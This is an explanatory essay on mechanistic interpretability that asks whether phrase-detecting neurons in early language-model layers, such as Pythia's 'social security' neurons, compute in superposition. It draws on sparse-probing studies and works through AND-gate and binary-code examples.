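# Do phrase-detecting neurons in early language-model layers compute in superposition?

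## Tokens, phrases and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The phrase "social security" is two tokens, although it has a single meaning. The early layers of some models contain neurons that respond to this phrase and to many unrelated phrases. The question is whether these neurons compute in superposition, meaning that a layer computes more new facts about its input than it has neurons.

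The best-known examples of phrase-detecting neurons come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for them in Pythia, an openly available suite of language models.

### Why a model merges tokens

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens before a model receives it. The splits are based on statistics, so some words are single tokens and others are divided into several. Spacing and capital letters also affect the splits. "Harvard" is one token when a space precedes it, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that it becomes "Har" and "vard" without the space. A person's full name takes at least two tokens, and most surnames take more than one. A run of n consecutive tokens is called an n-gram, and a run of two is a bigram. Some bigrams, such as "social security" and "prime factors", are compound words, which mean something different from what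 their two words mean separately.

The model first looks up a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. "Security" has the same embedding in "social security" as in "airport security", but "benefits" is a good guess for the next token after "social security" and a poor one after "airport security". A model can therefore predict the next token better if it represents the pair as a unit than if it uses only the two separate embeddings.

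When the merging fails, the model's predictions can be badly wrong. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) gave Llama 2-7B the word "advanced" split artificially in two different ways. Given "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same continuations as for the intact word, including "technology". But given "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

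The merging step is called detokenization. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that early layers map the somewhat arbitrary tokens onto words and phrases. They had seen many early neurons that fire on the last token of a word split into several tokens, such as the "ing" of "Trend" + "ing", and others that fire on "die" only in German, or only in Dutch. Their exploration was open-ended, and they called the resulting picture very preliminary. Their models also had an unusual nonlinearity designed to make neurons easier to interpret. They had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models.

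Later work has strengthened the hypothesis for words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) compared a model's internal vectors for real words split into several tokens with its vectors for nonwords. The two sets diverged substantially in the middle layers, and other experiments in the paper indicated that detokenization happens mainly in the early to middle layers. These results are evidence that models recognise words across token boundaries, but they don't show how models treat phrases made of whole words or what any single neuron contributes.

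### From two tokens to one neuron

All the language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer carries a vector through its layers at each token position, starting with the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, which is how layers communicate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

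Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In "social security", an MLP neuron at "security" can therefore depend on "social" only if an attention head has already copied information about "social" to that position. A head that copies information from the preceding token in this way is called a previous-token head. In Pythia, the attention and MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token and phrase detection can start no earlier than layer 1.

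The information that arrives at "security" is one more vector added to the stream, and the neuron has to detect it there. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the previous token is 'social'". Researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, and that the further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as though gender had its own direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, regard this linear picture as well supported, though they don't commit to one definition of a feature.

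An MLP neuron computes

neuron = nonlinearity(weights · input + bias).

The dot means multiplying each input number by its weight and adding up the products. Adding the bias to that sum gives the neuron's pre-activation. (The formula leaves out that the layer first rescales its input.) Suppose the weights point partly along the direction for "the previous token is 'social'" and partly along the direction for "the current token is 'security'". Then either token raises the pre-activation, and the two together raise it most. Gurnee and colleagues propose that a neuron detects "social security" this way.

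Whether the neuron does more than add depends on the nonlinearity. ReLU, the simplest common one, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Pythia uses GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. "Soft ReLU" is a fair description of GELU, which behaves much like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The two nearly match at 3, where GELU gives 2.996, and at −3, where it gives −0.004. The difference is larger at 1 and −1, where GELU gives 0.84 and −0.16.

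### One neuron as an AND gate

Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1, the neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1). There are four cases to check.

| x ("social" came before) | y ("security" is here) | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
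| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes the AND of its inputs. It needs the bias to do this, because the bias keeps the pre-activation at 0 when only one token is present, and the ReLU outputs a positive value only above 0. With a bias of 0, the outputs would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the neuron would just be adding its inputs.

Without the nonlinearity, no choice of weights gives an AND. A linear unit computes ax + by + c. To output 0 in the first row, it needs c = 0. To output 0 in the second and third rows, it then needs a and b to be 0, so its output in the fourth row is also 0. A GELU neuron works nearly as well as a ReLU neuron. With the same weights and bias, its outputs are −0.16, 0, 0 and 0.84. Tripling the weights and bias changes them to −0.004, 0, 0 and 2.996, about three times the ReLU outputs.

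Trained models seem to combine tokens in roughly this order, attention first and MLP second, at least at the scale of whole layers. Busigin and Pinter took words with their own token, split them artificially, and scored each split by how closely the model's late-layer vector matched the one for the intact word. They paired high-scoring splits with low-scoring ones, copied one component's output from the good run into the bad run, and measured how much this closed the gap between the two.

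Some pairs of words shared their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". For these, the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap in Llama 2-7B. Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these, the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries a signal specific to the earlier token, and the MLP combines that signal with the current token. Attention matters far less when there is nothing to merge. For ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", swapping the attention output closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

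Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. However, their method needs a single-token version of each word as a reference, so it cannot cover words that the tokenizer always splits. "Social security" has no single-token version either, so the claim that the model merges it in the same way is an extrapolation. Swapping a whole layer's output also cannot show whether any one neuron in that layer behaves like the gate in the table.

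### Many features on few neurons

A network could detect pairs by giving each its own AND gate, but this takes many neurons. Among m yes-or-no variables there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the naive scheme in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses one neuron for each, which comes to 499,500 neurons for 1,000 variables. Most pairs of tokens are not phrases worth detecting, but the list of useful ones may still be very long, and a network could use fewer neurons by letting phrases share them.

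A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They can't rule out some deep similarity between a paw and the front of a car, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons would not be polysemantic, because all three are cutlery. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the line between related and unrelated features is subjective for now. A polysemantic neuron is also easy to mistake for a specialised one, because someone who inspects only the inputs that excite it most may miss the features that activate it more weakly.

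Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. In its general sense, it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where the dimensions may be the neurons of a layer or the entries of the residual stream. This includes both storing features that earlier layers have computed and using shared neurons to compute new ones. The claim about phrase neurons concerns the computation of new features.

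*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how three features can fit into a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 from a common point, with the arrows 120° apart. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the vector is the first arrow. Its projections onto the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature strengths.

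The two readings of −½ are interference, the error in reading one feature caused by others that share its directions or neurons. In this case the ReLU removes it. When two features are on together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU cannot correct the two readings of ½, so both features come back at half strength. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when no features are on.

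Superposition is practical when features are sparse, meaning that each is off nearly all the time. If two independent features are each on in 1% of cases, they are both on in only one case in 10,000. Two different bigrams, such as "social security" and "prime factors", cannot end at the same token, so their features are never on together. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect superposition in phrase detection.

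Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. Suppose two features each sit on their own neuron, and both feature directions are rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and they don't need to overlap because there are only as many features as neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by what individual neurons respond to, and require that the features can still be read back to a stated accuracy.

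Researchers usually use a linear probe to check whether a layer carries a given feature. The probe is a small classifier that compares a weighted sum of the layer's activations with a threshold. To probe for "social security", one would record the activations at the end of that phrase and at the end of other bigrams that contain just one of the two words, then fit weights that separate the two sets. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which can use only a few neurons.

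A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. A low score can also mislead, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear reader would recover. The smallest example in Shi and colleagues stores two features on a single line, one as +1 and the other as −1. A reader with a ReLU recovers both unless they occur together, but the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each, however rare the features are.

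## What sparse probing found in Pythia

A probe that can use every neuron in a layer may detect a phrase without showing which neurons carry the information. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find those neurons, so they limited each probe to at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects "social security", one neuron carries enough information to tell that phrase from the other examples in the test.

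### The models and the probes

The study covers seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The research group EleutherAI trained all seven on the same collection of text, the Pile, in the same order and for the same number of steps, so the models differ mainly in size. The smallest has six layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384. Gurnee and colleagues probed these models for more than 100 features in ten groups, including the language of a text, parts of speech, facts about people and compound words.

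Trying every set of k neurons is impractical, since a layer of 2,048 neurons already contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. One shortcut is to take each neuron's average activation on examples with the phrase, subtract its average on examples without it, and keep the k neurons with the largest differences. A logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, then learns a weight for each one. The probes use the neurons' activations after the GELU.

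Three numbers describe how well a probe does on examples that it did not train on. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the phrase's real occurrences that it detects. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test has 2,000 examples with the phrase and 8,000 without it. A probe that flags no examples is right 80% of the time, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here. A probe that flags every example has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. A probe that correctly flags 1,900 examples with the phrase and wrongly flags 400 without it has a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.88.

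Gurnee and colleagues compared the shortcut with four other ways of choosing neurons, the slowest of which can prove that it has found the best set, given enough time. The choice made little difference. With one neuron, the shortcut had an average F1 of 0.832 and the slowest method 0.831, while a random baseline scored 0.573. With eight neurons, the shortcut scored 0.890 and the slowest method 0.902. These averages cover many kinds of feature, not just compound words, but they suggest that the findings do not depend on the selection method.

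### Twenty-one compound words

A probe's result depends heavily on its negative examples, the ones that lack the feature. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians' names, which may find a neuron that responds to any person's name if the negative examples are random tokens. Similarly, a neuron that responds to every "security" would look like a "social security" neuron if the negative examples were random text. The compound-word dataset avoids this by using only negative examples that contain one of the two words without the other.

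Gurnee and colleagues chose the phrases from the thousand most common alphabetic bigrams in the test portion of the Pile. They kept a bigram only if the probability of each word given the other was below 0.3. Without this filter, some phrases would have been easy to detect from one word. If "factors" rarely appeared without "prime" before it, for example, a neuron could detect "prime factors" from "factors" alone. They then selected the compound words from the remaining bigrams by hand.

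This left 21 phrases. Eight come from medicine and biology: "blood pressure", "side effects", "public health", "mental health", "control group", "clinical trials", "gene expression" and "cell lines". Three come from mathematics and physics: "prime factors", "second derivative" and "magnetic field". Five come from law and government: "social security", "human rights", "federal government", "third party" and "trial court". The other five are "credit card", "high school", "living room", "North America" and "social media".

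For each phrase XY, the dataset contains 24-token sequences from the Pile that end in one of three ways. The table uses "social security" as an example.

| Ending | Example | Sequences per phrase |
|---|---|---|
| XY, the phrase itself | "social security" | up to 2,000 |
| XW, the first word and then a different one | "social media" | up to 4,000 |
| ZY, a different word and then the second one | "airport security" | up to 4,000 |

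The probe uses only the activations at the last token. The dataset would have 210,000 sequences if every quota were full. It has 167,959, so the Pile's test portion must have held too few examples for some phrases.

A neuron loses points on this test only if it fails to respond to the phrase or responds to a near miss. A neuron that detects both "public health" and "mental health" loses points, because each phrase can appear among the near misses for the other. But a neuron that detects both "social security" and "prime factors" can get a perfect score for each, because the two phrases share no word. The dataset can therefore identify candidate neurons but cannot show whether they respond to anything else.

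### What the neurons responded to

On the dataset, many individual neurons separated a phrase from its near misses almost perfectly. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, between one and five neurons usually stood out for a given phrase, though the rest of the top 50 also had high F1 scores. Individual neurons also did better than random mixtures of neurons. Adding neurons to a probe steadily reduced its error up to a certain number, after which adding more didn't help. Gurnee and colleagues call it only plausible that this number indicates how many neurons the model really uses for a phrase.

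On ordinary text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. The main example is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. Across 300 million tokens of the Pile, it responded to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Gurnee and colleagues plotted many more of its triggers but thought they had found only a small fraction of them.

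Gurnee and colleagues also plotted neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models. Like N111, each responded to a mixture of unrelated n-grams. Neuron 0 is just the first in the numbering, so these seven neurons are closer to an arbitrary sample than the ones the probes picked out. But one neuron per model is too few to estimate what fraction of a layer behaves this way, and the study does not report that fraction.

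### How the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often interpret a neuron by running the model over a large amount of text and reading the passages that activate the neuron most. Gurnee and colleagues found that in 16 of N111's 20 strongest examples from 10 billion tokens, the neuron responded to "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" ("beauty"). Someone who read only those 20 examples would probably conclude, wrongly, that the neuron detects a piece of a German word.

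Searching more text does not solve this problem because the list contains only the strongest responses. A frequent German word can fill the list even if many other phrases activate the neuron slightly less strongly. Finding those phrases requires sampling from the whole range of activations or breaking the activations down by token.

A neuron can also get a high probe score while responding mostly to something else. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of scientific papers, they found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which are rare among randomly chosen tokens and so hardly affected the score. This problem is worse for the compound-word neurons, because many more unrelated phrases activate them and those phrases are almost absent from the dataset.

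### Three neurons for "social security"

When N111 is active, its output alone is not enough to tell whether the text contains "prime factors", "International Coven" or something else. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model can identify the phrase by combining neurons that all respond to it but otherwise respond to different things.

Gurnee and colleagues examined three neurons from the same layer that each respond to "social security" more strongly than to most bigrams containing just one of the words. Each neuron also responds to many other inputs, some of which activate it even more than "social security" does, so none of the three can identify the phrase on its own in ordinary text. But when they added the three activations together, the total for "social security" was almost perfectly separated from the totals for all the other token combinations they observed.

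A small example shows why adding the neurons' outputs helps. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security", while for "prime factors" one of them outputs 2 and the other two output 0. That one neuron responds more strongly to "prime factors", but the three outputs sum to 3 for "social security" and only 2 for "prime factors", so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. This works as long as other phrases activate only one of the three neurons, and not too strongly. If a second neuron also output 2 for "prime factors", the sum would be 4 and the threshold would fail.

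Such overlaps can be rare even when each neuron responds to many phrases. Suppose there are 100,000 phrases and each neuron responds to a random 1% of them, or 1,000 phrases. An unrelated phrase then has a one-in-a-million chance of activating all three neurons, so probably none does. Training may not distribute phrases at random, but this example shows how a few ambiguous neurons can together identify a phrase fairly precisely.

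A feature that takes several neurons to detect is not always in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example that a model could represent the feature "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would then need three neurons, although none of them is polysemantic. The "social security" neurons don't fit this description well, because each one responds more strongly to the whole phrase than to most near misses and also has many unrelated triggers.

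Gurnee and colleagues made similar plots for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. They believed that "social security" was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model. The plots are good evidence that a few polysemantic neurons together contain enough information to identify a phrase. However, the researchers chose the neurons and added their activations themselves, so the plots don't show that the model identifies the phrase in the same way.

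### Recall, precision and model size

All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision. They missed few occurrences of their phrase but also responded to some similar text. Gurnee and colleagues note that this could mean a neuron represents something broader than the phrase, and that it is also consistent with superposition.

This is weak evidence for superposition, because the design of the test also favours recall over precision. The dataset has about four near misses for every real occurrence. The probe in the earlier calculation, with 1,900 correct detections and 400 false ones, misclassifies 5% of each group, yet its recall is 0.95 and its precision only 0.83. The training procedure also gives the real occurrences extra weight because they are the smaller class, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that this favours recall over precision. The false detections here are responses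 to near misses, so we learn little from them about the unrelated phrases that make a neuron polysemantic.

Model size had little effect on how many neurons were needed to represent compound words, whereas larger models needed fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of neurons in a probe from 256 to 1 for each model and recording the best F1 in any layer. They suggest that common phrases are so useful for prediction that even small models learn them, and that larger models go on to learn rarer features.

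The flat curves don't show whether larger models stop sharing neurons between phrases. They measure how many neurons it takes to tell a phrase from its near misses, and a neuron with one trigger can do as well on that measure as a neuron with a thousand. Each layer of the largest model has eight times as many neurons as a layer of the smallest, which is a reason to expect less sharing. But a larger model could also use its additional neurons to detect more phrases, and the amount of sharing might then stay the same.

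### How far the Pythia results reach

All of these neurons come from one family of models trained on one dataset, and the largest model studied has 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues thought it unlikely, but possible, that their results were specific to Pythia. They used the early V0 release of the models, which EleutherAI has since updated, so neuron 111 in the current version may not respond to the same phrases.

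The 21 phrases are also a narrow sample, since all are very common and the researchers made the final choice by hand. Rarer phrases might be harder to detect, or the model might not represent them at all. The surrounding text may have made the test easier. A passage that ends in "social security" is more likely to be about pensions than one that ends in "airport security", so a neuron that responds to the topic could separate some of the examples without detecting the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably contains such clues.

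The study also leaves open whether the compound-word neurons affect the model's predictions. One way to test this is ablation, which means fixing a neuron's output at 0 and measuring what changes, but Gurnee and colleagues report no ablation of these neurons. They did ablate neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text. Ablating one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model increased its prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average, compared with 0.2% for one in the largest model. They also ablated neurons associated with facts about people and found very limited effects.

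### Dedicated neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) gives a different picture of early layers, based on Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is exactly 0 when it is inactive. This makes it possible to list every token or n-gram that activated a neuron in the study's sample of over 5 million tokens.

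They found many neurons that each respond to one word. A neuron counted as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if at most five such tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these neurons. Most respond to variants of the same word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

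Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that detect trigrams (three-token sequences), using the same 95% thresholds but allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models had more trigram detectors, and the number of trigrams they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. Each layer mostly covered trigrams that earlier layers had not. They also counted how many bigrams it took to account for 95% of a neuron's activations. This number was lower in larger models.

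Voita and colleagues explain these results by arguing that the simple patterns in early layers are few enough for a model to give some of them their own neurons. This is almost the opposite of the explanation from Gurnee and colleagues, who expect neurons to be shared in early layers because there are so many useful n-grams. Voita and colleagues also found that in some early layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of text. A model that was short of neurons would probably not leave so many idle, although some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

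The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the two explanations. Voita and colleagues looked for specialised neurons, and finding thousands of them does not show that the others are specialised too. Their trigram test is also fairly loose. The 50 trigrams need not have anything in common, so a neuron with several dozen unrelated triggers could pass. A neuron that responds to one rare token could also pass if the token appears in only a few trigrams. The sample was about a sixtieth the size of the one behind the plot of N111, so it would have missed many rare triggers.

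Architecture may explain part of the difference. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no permanently inactive neurons, and its neurons are not specialised like those of the other OPT models. It also rescales activations after each attention and MLP block, while the others rescale them before. If this small change has such an effect within one family, Pythia and OPT could well differ in how much their early neurons are shared among features.

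### Newer models and 1,500 phrases

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published a much larger version of the compound-word test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They tested neurons in three newer models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. From a billion tokens of web text, they kept bigrams that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough near misses. They then selected the 1,500 whose words were most strongly associated, meaning that the words occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Each phrase had 1,600 real occurrences and 1,600 near misses, 800 of each kind.

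Unlike the neurons in Pythia, each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through the nonlinearity and multiplies the result by the other. The output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two signs as separate units.

They measured performance with the AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen real occurrence higher than a randomly chosen near miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also took the best single neuron for each phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. The table gives the range of average AUCs over the first six layers. "Routed" neurons belong to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its blocks of neurons.

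| Neurons | AUC with one neuron | AUC with eight neurons | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

The AUCs broadly agree with the results from Pythia. One neuron usually separates a phrase from its near misses fairly well, and eight neurons do so almost perfectly. But in the two models without routing, the best neuron's strongest example almost never contains the phrase. N111's strongest example would not contain "prime factors" either, because German words dominate its strongest examples. We would expect this if early neurons in newer models also respond to many unrelated phrases.

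We would also expect this if the neurons didn't detect the phrases at all. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that a sparse probe can do well with a neuron that is only correlated with a concept and doesn't represent it. The strongest example alone isn't enough to distinguish such a neuron from a polysemantic phrase detector. Distinguishing them requires looking at weaker activations across ordinary text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Pythia.

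Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same check on transcoders, wide networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. For Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6% with one training method and 21.7% with another, although the two transcoders had similar AUCs. The Gemma result shows that a network with many more units can learn a separate detector for most of these phrases from the same inputs. It does not show that the original model has such detectors, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether it does.

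Unlike the other neurons, the routed neurons in Gemma 4 include a match for about one phrase in five. Each layer of that model has 90,112 routed neurons, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. This would be expected if phrases share neurons because neurons are scarce, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence as preliminary.

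## Representing in superposition and computing in superposition

Three Pythia neurons together single out "social security", although each also responds to many other phrases. Earlier steps in the model may already have computed which phrase is present, with the neurons only carrying this information in compressed form. Or the neurons may compute it themselves, with each one helping to detect many phrases. The layer computes in superposition only in the second case.

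### Storing features and making new ones

A superposed representation, such as the three arrows in a plane, stores more features than it has dimensions, and a reader can still recover their values with acceptable accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as compression, because the features exist before the network stores them. They expect to find it in the residual stream and in the vectors that attention heads use internally. Pythia's token embeddings are a simple case, since the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and even the largest model in the study uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each.

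A layer with d neurons computes in superposition if it produces more than d new features and each can be recovered from the neurons' outputs. A feature is new if no weighted sum of the layer's inputs already gives its value. The AND of two tokens is new, but "the previous token is 'social'" is not new if an attention head has already added that information to the layer's inputs.

Interference is also harder to control when a layer computes. When a layer only stores features, the interference between two features depends only on how much their directions overlap. Gurnee and colleagues believe nonlinear units add much more interference, in ways they did not fully understand.

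A layer that computes 10,000 phrases on 2,000 neurons also stores those phrases in superposition, since its activations have only 2,000 dimensions. But a layer can store phrases without computing them. If every ReLU in a layer has a positive input, the ReLUs change nothing, and the layer only rescales and adds up the features it received. A probe might detect more phrases in that layer than it has neurons, even though earlier layers computed them all.

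Gurnee and colleagues classify superposition among neurons as computational, but *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* cites their Pythia result only as evidence of how common superposition is in language models. The paper also predicts that networks which rely heavily on superposition will have few features represented by only one or a handful of neurons, because its constructions spread each feature over many neurons. The one to five neurons that stand out for each compound word do not fit this prediction well. However, Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model uses more neurons for a phrase than a probe needs to detect it.

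### Eight names on six neurons

A small network shows how a layer can compute more conjunctions than it has neurons. It must recognise eight athletes by name. Its input is 16 numbers, one for each first name and one for each last name. The numbers for one first name and one last name are set to 1, and the rest are 0.

Each neuron is assigned four athletes. It has a weight of 1 on their first and last names, a weight of 0 on all other names, and a bias of −1. It therefore outputs 1 if the first and last names in the input both have a weight of 1, and 0 otherwise.

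| Athlete | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1, 2, 3 |
| Tim Duncan | 1, 2, 6 |
| Babe Ruth | 1, 5, 3 |
| Peyton Manning | 1, 5, 6 |
| Serena Williams | 4, 2, 3 |
| Lionel Messi | 4, 2, 6 |
| Usain Bolt | 4, 5, 3 |
| Roger Federer | 4, 5, 6 |

Each athlete activates three neurons, and no two athletes activate the same three. The table is a three-digit binary code. Neurons 1 and 4 stand for the two values of the first digit, neurons 2 and 5 for the second, and neurons 3 and 6 for the third.

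For "Michael Jordan", neurons 1, 2 and 3 each compute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The other three compute 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the six outputs add up to 3. For the crossed pair "Michael Duncan", "Michael" reaches neurons 1, 2 and 3, and "Duncan" reaches neurons 1, 2 and 6. Neurons 1 and 2 output 1, but neurons 3 and 6 receive only one name each and output 0, so the total is 2. A threshold of 2.5 accepts all eight athletes and rejects every crossed pair, because the codes of two different athletes differ in at least one digit.

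The total shows only that one of the eight athletes is present. To check for a particular athlete, a reader can average that athlete's three neurons. The average for Michael Jordan is 1 when the input is "Michael Jordan" and at most 2/3 for any other input. A reader can therefore detect eight conjunctions from six neurons.

The number of neurons saved grows quickly with the length of the list. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible names and requires two more neurons, so 64 names need 12 neurons and 65,536 names need 32. But the names become harder to tell apart. With 32 neurons, each name activates 16 of them, and a crossed pair can activate 15 of those 16. The average is then 15/16 instead of 1, and a little noise could hide the difference.

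The network also works only if no two athletes share a name. Suppose "Michael" also belonged to an athlete whose neurons were 4, 5 and 6. "Michael" would then have a weight of 1 on all six neurons, and "Michael" followed by any last name would reach a total of 3. Real phrases often share words, as "public health" and "mental health" do.

### How accurately a reader can recover a feature

The average for Michael Jordan separates that name from all others, but it is not an accurate measure of the feature, since it is 2/3 for "Michael Duncan" when the correct value is 0. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* defines one standard for separation and another for accuracy.

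The lower standard is weak linear representation. Let a(x) be the layer's activations on input x. The layer weakly represents a feature if there is a weight vector r such that

r · a(x₁) < r · a(x₂)

whenever x₁ lacks the feature and x₂ has it. The gap between the two values can be as small as you like. The six-neuron network meets this standard for every athlete.

The higher standard is ε-linear representation, where ε is a chosen error limit. If f(x) is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, there must be a weight vector r such that

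|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x. The readout may also include a constant. Subtracting 1/3 from the average for Michael Jordan gives 2/3 for the right name and something between −1/3 and 1/3 for every other input. The largest error is then 1/3, and no other weights on the six neurons can reduce it. In the 32-neuron version, the smallest achievable error is 15/32. At an error of 1/2, the readings for "present" and "absent" could coincide.

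Errors need to stay small because later layers build on earlier ones. If a later neuron computes the AND of two features, each with an error below ε, its pre-activation is off by less than 2ε. The ReLU cannot increase this error, so the neuron's output is also off by less than 2ε. Separability alone does not guarantee this bound.

The paper goes further and claims that sometimes no MLP layer can separate the AND of two separable features, but its example does not support this. The two features are "u is positive" and "v is positive", where u and v are numbers. A ReLU layer can compute the smaller number as u − ReLU(u − v), with u itself written as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). The result is positive exactly when both numbers are. The weakness of separability is instead that the gap may be too small to survive any noise.

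Separability is also poor evidence that a layer has computed anything. The "social security" AND gate has two inputs, x for the first token and y for the second. Their sum is 2 for the phrase and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 detects the phrase without any AND gate. A probe on neurons that only add their inputs could therefore get a perfect score. Even the higher standard rules this out only if ε is small enough. The readout (x + y)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 in the four cases, so its error is never more than 1/4. A linear readout of the neurons' outputs would need an error below 1/4 to show that they have computed an AND.

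A nonlinear reader can do better. To detect Michael Jordan, it can compute ReLU(3 · average − 2), which is 1 for that name and 0 for everything else. But this takes an extra neuron in the next layer for each name, so the network saves no neurons overall.

Later layers can also use information from outside the layer to distinguish features that share a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, for a total of 200 features. An active neuron alone doesn't show which of its two features is present, but later layers can distinguish them if the residual stream already indicates whether the text is code or fiction. Each feature uses only one neuron here, so adding up several neurons, as in the "social security" plot, is not the only way for features to share neurons.

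### Why a shared neuron must respond to crossed pairs

In the six-neuron network, neuron 1 responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" but also, wrongly, to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued while studying how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

Suppose a neuron's input is additive, meaning that the first name and the last name each contribute a fixed amount to the pre-activation. Write these contributions as M and T for the first names and J and D for the last names, and write b for the bias. Then

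(M + J + b) + (T + D + b) = (M + D + b) + (T + J + b).

If a ReLU neuron responds to both real names, both terms on the left are positive. The right side is then positive too, so at least one crossed pair must also activate the neuron.

The neuron can sometimes avoid one of the two errors. If "Michael" and "Duncan" each contribute 3, "Tim" and "Jordan" each contribute −1, and the bias is −1, the pre-activation is 1 for both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan". It is −3 for "Tim Jordan", so the neuron does not fire on that pair. But it is 5 for "Michael Duncan", so the neuron responds more strongly to that wrong name than to either real one.

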